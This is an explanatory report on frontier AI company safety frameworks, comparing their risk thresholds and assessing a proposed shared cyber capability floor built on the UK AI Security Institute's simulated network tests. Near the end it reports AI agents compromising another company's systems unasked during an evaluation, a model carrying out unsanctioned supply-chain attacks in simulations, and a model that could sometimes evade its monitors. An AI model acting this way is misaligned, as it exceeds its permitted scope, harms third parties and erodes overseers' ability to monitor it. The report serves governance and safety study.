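# Common risk tiers for frontier AI: why company safety frameworks are hard to harmonise, and whether shared capability tiers could work internationally

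## What company safety frameworks are and how they differ

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which safeguards, tests or halts each dangerous capability or risk in its models will trigger. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and their frameworks address large-scale harms, such as biological weapons, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that sabotage human oversight. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and eleven other companies followed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

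Companies can use the same words in these documents and mean different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, roughly existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with statutory definitions in separate papers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with its legal duties in mind, and notes there that its older and better-known policy may define catastrophic risk differently. Because even one company may use the term in two senses, a regulator who knows that two companies both manage catastrophic risk still knows rather little about whether they would act at the same point.

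Harmonisation means a common minimum requirement and a shared way of measuring whether it applies, not just shared words. The floor is the minimum trigger that every company would have to respect, though companies could still be stricter.

### How a framework works

One danger is that people with a basic science education could make a known biological weapon with a model's help. To address it, a company begins with a threat model, which is a plausible route from the AI system to the harm. In this case, someone asks the model for instructions, gets stuck in the laboratory, asks again and eventually succeeds. The company then sets a capability threshold, such as the point at which the model gives such people significant help.

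*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes how Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials with novices to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. It also checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of biology questions.

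If the results put a model at or near the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Anthropic's current safeguards for this threat include classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether these measures are sufficient and report their decision to the board.

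The company makes each of these choices itself, and changing any one of them changes what the rule requires. For example, a strict threshold may never trigger any action if the test for it is weak.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document", and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Seoul commitments made frameworks common among the companies that kept their word, but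 each company still wrote its own thresholds.

The three earliest adopters now use different terms. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

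OpenAI was still using these levels on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. The levels may soon change. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. By the end of the month, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was working on a further framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risk.

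Google DeepMind builds its policy around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The current edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels, covering weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and two stages of automated AI research. The April edition also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover significant but less than severe harm. An alert threshold just below each critical level serves as an early warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the new levels but found the governance section thin and the company's own judgment still subject to little outside accountability.

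Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. Earlier versions used AI Safety Levels, which were modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories and set required controls for each level. Anthropic had also promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a table of four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might carry out sabotage), and automated research in key domains. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do as a company and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own. For the industry, it mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument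 that the risk is low, because it had come to find fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The company also committed to new disclosures, chiefly public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review required in some cases.

Opinions on the rewrite were divided. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but said the net effect depends on how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The employee who led the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, although it had been easy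 to get the impression of a binding promise to pause. Both accounts can be true, since the policy contained an escape clause and people still planned around the promise.

Anthropic's rewrite also matters for any common scheme. A risk tier is one band on an ordered scale of capability or risk, with its safeguards fixed in advance. Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but stopped fixing most of the safeguards in advance. At almost the same time, Google DeepMind was adding a lower band to its own scale.

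### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in a model which, once reached, triggers a set response. A company can test for it before release, at least in principle. A risk threshold is a level of expected or likely harm which triggers a set response. It lies closer to what people care about, but no laboratory test can produce it, since harm also depends on how many people try and what happens when they succeed:

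expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

To illustrate the difference between capability and risk with invented numbers, suppose 50 groups a year try to release a pathogen, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 500 deaths a year. A model that triples the chance of success raises this to 1,500. A capability test might detect the tripling, but the risk is the additional 1,000 deaths a year. A company that assumed 5 groups instead of 50 would estimate 100 additional deaths from the same test results.

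Some thresholds mix the two. According to Rijo, Google DeepMind's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies only when a model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that produces additional expected harm at severe scale. To apply that rule, Google has to estimate the number of attackers as well as the model's ability.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, so the measure appeals to lawmakers deciding which companies a law should cover. But it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Company frameworks have mainly used a related measure to decide when to test models. From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted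 for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training.

### What comparisons of the frameworks found

METR went through the twelve frameworks looking for nine elements, and found them unevenly spread.

| Element | Frameworks containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
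| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out full capabilities | 7 |

Companies agree most on the elements that leave them the most discretion. Every company provides for updating its policy, but only seven commit to testing in a way that avoids underestimating the model's capabilities. A common capability threshold would depend on that commitment, because a developer that does not test thoroughly will find its model below any threshold. METR's count covers only whether an element is present, and METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially. The count is also partly out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and listed the company among the eight with conditions for halting development. Two months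 later, Anthropic made its firm commitments to delay depend on its competitors' position.

The organisation SaferAI made a more demanding comparison. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

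The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve. It reached 54%, three times the median. The ceiling was highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. The low score for risk analysis is discouraging for harmonisation because this category covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would recognise that a model had reached that amount. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying a measurable condition.

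Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies often qualified major steps, such as a pause, with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left unclear who had the final say.

A score of 18% is weak evidence about how dangerous a company is. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and they judged whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since older industries developed their practices over decades by learning from accidents. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because at least one AI company had already committed in writing to each practice counted in the ceiling.

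### Where the frameworks fail to line up

Six kinds of mismatch recur when one tries to set one company's threshold beside another's.

- Companies track different categories of danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyber attacks, while Anthropic's current table has no row for them. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework.
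- Within a shared category they measure different things. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because they are more flexible. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model might stay below Meta's threshold simply because another model already offers the same help.
- The baselines differ. For weapons, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares with the best AI models of 2023.
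- Outsiders often cannot tell in advance which test will decide the matter. Anthropic stopped prescribing its evaluations in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart, and judgment then has to fill the gap. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".
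- Reaching a threshold has different consequences. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard had to stop, reasoning that weapons misuse was likelier to come through a trick that unlocks the public model than through theft. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for weapons in April 2026 and cited insider threats among the reasons. Consequences also vary with the release condition: who can use a model and how, whether internal staff only, vetted customers, the public, or anyone who downloads the weights.
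- Companies can rewrite the text. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind four in 23 months.

A company's rewriting of its own framework is the hardest of these to judge from outside. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of its policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that short intervals had led staff to do rushed and less informative testing, which is plausible. A sceptic would add that the company extended a deadline it had missed. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log and stated reasons, observers cannot easily distinguish honest adaptation from weakening. Anthropic publishes both, so outsiders can at least debate whether its changes are justified.

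### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies' safety frameworks take account of what their rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its updated framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. According to a summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

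Anthropic's version is the most elaborate. If it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. In a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, the case that worries people most, Anthropic makes no binding promise but would "strongly consider" a pause.

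The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models or tools already create. In the invented example above, a new model raised expected deaths from 500 to 1,500 a year. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards had already raised them to 1,250. The new model's developer can correctly say that its model adds only 250. If two companies have equally capable models on the market, each can say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing. Expected deaths stay at 1,500 a year, but no company has crossed its threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively in this way.

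Anthropic puts some checks on its own use of the marginal risk argument. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and the company must use its risk report to cover the competitive landscape and acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. How far this holds depends on the developer's lead, since a pause by one far in front would slow the frontier, while a pause by one of several equals might not. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but the incentive to keep going exists anyway, and no company can remove it by redrafting its own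 policy. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders made a similar case in late 2026, calling for common standards so that developers who put safety first would not lose out competitively.

Conditional promises could also raise standards. If each company pledged to match the others' safeguards, they might all keep to a higher standard without any of them having to act alone. But each would need to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which of its scenarios applies. A large part of the reason is that companies keep tests private and set thresholds that can't be compared.

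### What the variety has been good for

The differences have been useful. In 2023 nobody knew which thresholds would prove workable, and separate frameworks let companies find out without much disruption. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Thirteen months later the company changed that trigger to a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had described, did not call for those safeguards. An international minimum standard drawn up in 2023 could well have included the original trigger, and states are slower to amend their agreements than companies are to amend their policies.

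Companies have not converged on one design. OpenAI cut its scale from four levels to two in 2025, and a year later Google DeepMind added a lower level to its own. Anthropic, after eighteen months of using safety levels, wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That observation counts against any scheme that would give a model a single level for all dangers. It still allows a separate scale for each danger. The companies now mostly work this way, so their thresholds can be compared one risk at a time.

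## Cyber attack thresholds and two models released in April 2026

Cyber attacks are a good first risk to compare because a public institute has run the same test on rival companies' models. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. Of the two companies, only OpenAI had a threshold for this kind of ability in its safety framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the two models as a test case for a common floor.

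### The same test on both models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the test, a simulated network called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder, it contains around 20 machines, and a model starts without login credentials and has to reach a protected database. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 trials. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed them in 6 of 10. No model from before 2026 had completed all 32.

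The gap between the two models is probably smaller than this suggests. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview had 3 completions in 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 6 came from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and that GPT-5.5 scored 3 in the same round. Mythos Preview therefore led by 3 to 2 in the first like-for-like comparison and by 6 to 3 in the second. Ten trials are too few to separate models this close. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more completions would still appear about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's expert-level single tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

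The companies responded differently to roughly the same level of ability. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards to the public model, started a Trusted Access programme for vetted users and published its test results. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to trigger. In version 2.2 of its policy, it had described the abilities that worried it, such as finding new chains of exploitable flaws, but said the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in its February 2026 rewrite without settling either.

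Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Its framework allowed this caution but did not require it. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had amended the framework to make clear that it could pause development whenever it thought appropriate. At the end of April, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but generally available.

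So Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, limited access more tightly than the company that had one. A company without a threshold may still have safeguards. But Anthropic's caution was unwritten, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the restriction from its policy or known what result would lift it. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking any written cyber commitment. A competitor willing to match its restraint would also have had no stated trigger to copy.

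### Capability-based and outcome-based triggers

OpenAI's High level applies if a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. This trigger is capability-based because it depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's single critical cyber level is outcome-based. It applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on who is attacking whom as well as on the model.

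A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level but stay below Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers can get access to it. Anterola and colleagues still think the two companies have roughly the same harm in mind, and that a common floor at this level is feasible. They found no equivalent to OpenAI's higher level, Critical, at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares more companies. Amazon and Microsoft refer to the help a model gives a person of a stated skill level. Magic's conditions include a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. xAI relied on a basic refusal policy,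 and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying thresholds. The researchers also note that Anthropic had sorted cyber offences into risk tiers in a separate compliance document but had not explicitly linked the tiers to thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues object that many of these thresholds rely only on capability tests and have little connection to evidence about harm. They would rather combine evidence about AI models, attackers and defences in a probability model that analysts update as information comes in. Outcome-based triggers, however, rely on a company's own estimates of attackers and damage, which outsiders would struggle to check.

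Results on AISI's simulated networks do not establish whether a model meets either kind of trigger, because AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. GPT-5.5 completed the network in two of ten trials, which does not show that it could defeat a reasonably hardened target and shows even less about expected harm. OpenAI's classifications did not follow results on this test. OpenAI had already treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, yet the only OpenAI model from that month in Anterola and colleagues' results, GPT-5.3 Codex, completed the network in none of its 10 trials.

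### Translating capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues put the two kinds of trigger on one scale by estimating the yearly harm that a model of a given ability would add. They calculate expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) for ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to national-scale operations by states.

Anterola and colleagues start from a world without AI, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. That figure comes from a study by Lukosiute and colleagues, which drew on surveys of victims and on global security spending and gave a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack, choosing numbers that add up to the total. For example, they assume 80 million attempts a year to phish for passwords, a 10% success rate and $10,000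 of harm per success, which makes $80 billion.

Next they add the attacks that AI makes possible. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview they assume 20% more phishing attempts, of which 12% succeed:

16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies they assume 5,000 more attempts and take the chance of success directly from AISI's test, where the model completed 6 of 10 trials:

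5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten kinds of attack together come to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

The paper then multiplies the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access and about 0.5 for a public service with safety filters. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safety measures and build the model into their own attack tools. For vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. For internal use, it is nearly zero.

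The authors compare the results with a benchmark of $1 billion, borrowed from the definition of catastrophic risk in American state laws. To keep a model at the level of Mythos Preview under it, a company would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5% of what public access would bring. All of these figures move in proportion to the baseline:

| Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access | Added by access for vetted customers | Highest exposure that stays under $1 billion |
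|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.06 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $0.63 billion | 0.74% |

Public access exceeds the benchmark in every row, although the exposure a company could allow varies tenfold. Access for vetted customers stays below the benchmark in every row, but at the top of the range it would exceed the benchmark if the true multiplier were twice the one used.

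### How much the numbers can bear

Anterola and colleagues assumed values for the added attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure multipliers. They say so repeatedly and warn against using the figures for release decisions. Only the overall baseline has a firm outside source, but it doesn't match the legal definition because it includes spending on defence.

They place most weight on the finding that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion whichever baseline is used. That threshold is low, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the central baseline. Any widely available tool that increased the world's cybercrime by that share would exceed it, and a program that only improved the grammar of scam emails might do so. They estimate that a model that never completes AISI's network would still add $49.9 billion a year, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which has 2 completions.

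The benchmark is part of the problem, because the $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total, made up largely of small frauds. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses the figure only as an order of magnitude. But nearly every capable public model is far above the line on this scale, so the calculation is of little help in deciding where to set a cyber threshold.

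The remaining $18 billion comes from AISI's test. It is the difference between a model that never completes the practice network and one that completes it in 6 of 10 trials. This amount depends on treating success on an undefended practice network as success against real companies. The paper also estimates the same probability by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. It does not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

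Some of the assumptions lower the estimate. One is that AI helps only with the additional attacks, so criminals who were already active gain nothing. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that alone would add $16 billion. According to the paper, an autonomous system could also launch attacks at machine speed, in which case the number of attempts would no longer depend on the number of criminals.

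The largest omission, in contrast, makes the total too high. The model sets the effect of all defensive uses of AI at zero, although a system that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. The authors believe, without citing a measurement, that defensive AI is most mature in these areas. If defence cancelled half of that part, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from intrusions into large companies.

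Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Fixing these flaws should make intrusions harder, but only if it happens before attackers find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic cut the time it gives software makers to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30, for reports made from January 2027, because it thinks other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Even with phishing and fraud eliminated, defenders would have to prevent about 95% of the remaining harm to bring it under $1 billion and change the verdict on public access.

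The exercise is more useful as a list of what an auditor would need to measure. A company that restricts a dangerous model to vetted customers is claiming that its checks exclude nearly all the people who would misuse it. To test that claim, an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the safeguards and monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well the company protects the weights. Few of these numbers are public, so two companies can both describe their access as "trusted" while exposing the world to very different amounts of risk.

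### A floor that comes down to one success

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed floor on full completion of AISI's network, not on the dollar figures. They argue that the first full completion marks a real change in what models can do, and that a company whose model achieves it should have to apply stronger safeguards. Every company would use the same test set-up, the same budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a number of trials fixed in advance. If this floor had existed in April, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have triggered it.

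They wanted to keep one lucky trial from deciding the verdict, so they worded the rule in terms of a confidence bound. The floor applies when the exact (Clopper–Pearson) lower bound on the model's success rate is above zero. This bound is roughly the lowest true success rate still plausible given the results. It is about 2.5% after 2 successes in 10 trials, about 0.25% after 1, and zero after none.

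A single success is therefore always enough to lift the bound above zero, however many trials there are, and the statistical wording adds nothing to a rule of "at least one completion". The rule does have the merit that it never raises a false alarm, because a model that truly cannot complete the attack never will. But it can easily miss a model that sometimes can. If the true success rate is *p* and there are *n* trials, the chance that the model triggers the floor is

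1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, ten trials give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| True success rate | Chance of triggering the floor in 10 trials | In 30 trials | In 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

This matters for harmonisation because a common floor is meant to treat companies equally. If two companies each ran ten trials on a model with a 5% success rate, there would be a 48% chance that only one of them triggered the floor. A company that could choose its own number of trials would also have a reason to run few.

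The authors preferred "any completion" to a cut-off such as 5% because they would have had to justify the specific value. But the number of trials implicitly sets a cut-off anyway. It would be clearer to name the success rate that matters and require the company to show that its model falls below it. Ten failures in a row would not be enough, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To rule out a 5% success rate with the usual 95% confidence, a company would need 59 straight failures, using up to 5.9 billion tokens. AISI has released a tool that stops testing once the estimates are precise enough, which might reduce the number of trials needed, provided every company used the same stopping rule.

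Requiring the lower bound to exceed 5% would be a worse fix. A model would then need 3 successes in 10, so GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the floor with its first result and reached it with its second.

### Token budgets, saturated tests and higher rungs

The fixed token budget also helps determine where the floor lies. AISI's researchers found that models got up to 59% further when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, and a well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the regulator's limit. A common budget makes companies' results comparable, but it does not establish the most a model can do. Regulators would need to review the budget regularly, much as they would the threshold itself.

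They would also have to decide when companies must test again. Mythos Preview's score doubled between two checkpoints of nominally the same model. Chance may explain some of the rise because there were so few trials, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. If companies tested only when they launched a model under a new name, they could miss changes of this size.

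Saturation is another difficulty. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a popular set of cyber challenges, because models already scored about 93% on it. On AISI's own shorter tasks, models succeed so often without the usual token cap that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The simulated networks have stayed useful for longer, but once every leading model completes one, the floor will apply to all of them and won't help identify which needs the most attention. AISI is building harder networks with active defences, which should come closer to what the companies' thresholds describe.

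Partly for this reason, the authors propose a ladder whose lowest rung is the first full completion. The higher rungs are the autonomous discovery of new flaws and then complete intrusions into hardened targets. When they wrote in July, they thought models had already reached the discovery rung for open-source software, citing TitanCA, a system that had found 203 confirmed zero-days. TitanCA consists of several AI agents working together, so a regulator would have to decide whether the ability belongs to the underlying model or to the tools someone has built around it, and the answer affects which company has to respond.

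Cyber abilities do not all improve at the same rate. One outside analysis cited in the paper found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The paper therefore proposes tracking the two abilities separately.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities, which are at the upper end of the company's own scale. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions, including in training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

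A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first condition. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit development, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination (test answers appearing in training data), so it built a private test from 20 recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

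This puts Astra past the discovery rung of Anterola and colleagues' ladder for hardened software as well as open-source code. There is less published evidence about complete intrusions into defended organisations, and it is harder to check than AISI's results. Another laboratory could repeat a test on a standard network, but could not easily repeat a private test or an expert's judgement about one company's model. A shared rung at the bottom of the ladder is therefore much closer to being practical than one at the top.

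OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's most capable model ever to be broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Its framework allows the public release of a model at Critical, its highest danger level, if the company judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic, which had no threshold, had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. An outsider who knows a company's threshold, or even that a model has crossed it, therefore cannot tell who will be able to use the model.

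Nobody can yet check a release against an exposure target, because no published figure gives the share of real attackers whom the whole system of safeguards stops. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a refusal rate on test prompts doesn't measure that share. Suppose, as an illustration, that the other 8.5% did measure exposure. To reach the 1.5% that Anterola and colleagues calculated for a weaker model, OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop about five in six of the attempts that Astra didn't refuse. They may well do so, since the company also uses classifiers, account checks and monitoring.

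### Harm without an attacker

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also cover the possibility that the system carries out a cyber attack nobody asked for, a danger the expected-harm model leaves out. AI agents had already done this during a cyber evaluation at OpenAI, when they compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

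Anterola and colleagues assign internal use an exposure of nearly zero, counting only insiders, break-ins and theft of the model. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this is too low, because it began inside a developer, before customer access was a factor. A cyber floor that applied only on release would not have covered it.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour is mixed. When OpenAI simulated the same evaluation with tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because they come from different situations, but they make it hard to treat a company's own test for this danger as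 conclusive. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so monitoring gives less assurance than it did with the previous model.

### Anthropic's tiers of access

Anthropic has still not added a cyber threshold to its safety framework, whose latest known version is from July 2026, but it has developed tiers for users. In October it merged Project Glasswing with an existing verification programme and created three levels of access. Defense Access is for organisations that protect their own systems. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

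Anthropic also tested the tiers' effects by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each under every setting, according to Help Net Security. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other 4 succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

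The same model thus succeeded in 0%, 8% or 68% of attempts, depending on its intended users. Under a capability threshold based on the 68%, the model would count as equally dangerous in all three settings. A threshold based on the 0% would not account for people who get around the safeguards or obtain access under a false identity. Anthropic's figures cover only the blocking, not how many attackers could pass the verification or how many could trick the public version. Calculating Anterola and colleagues' exposure multipliers would require both of those numbers.

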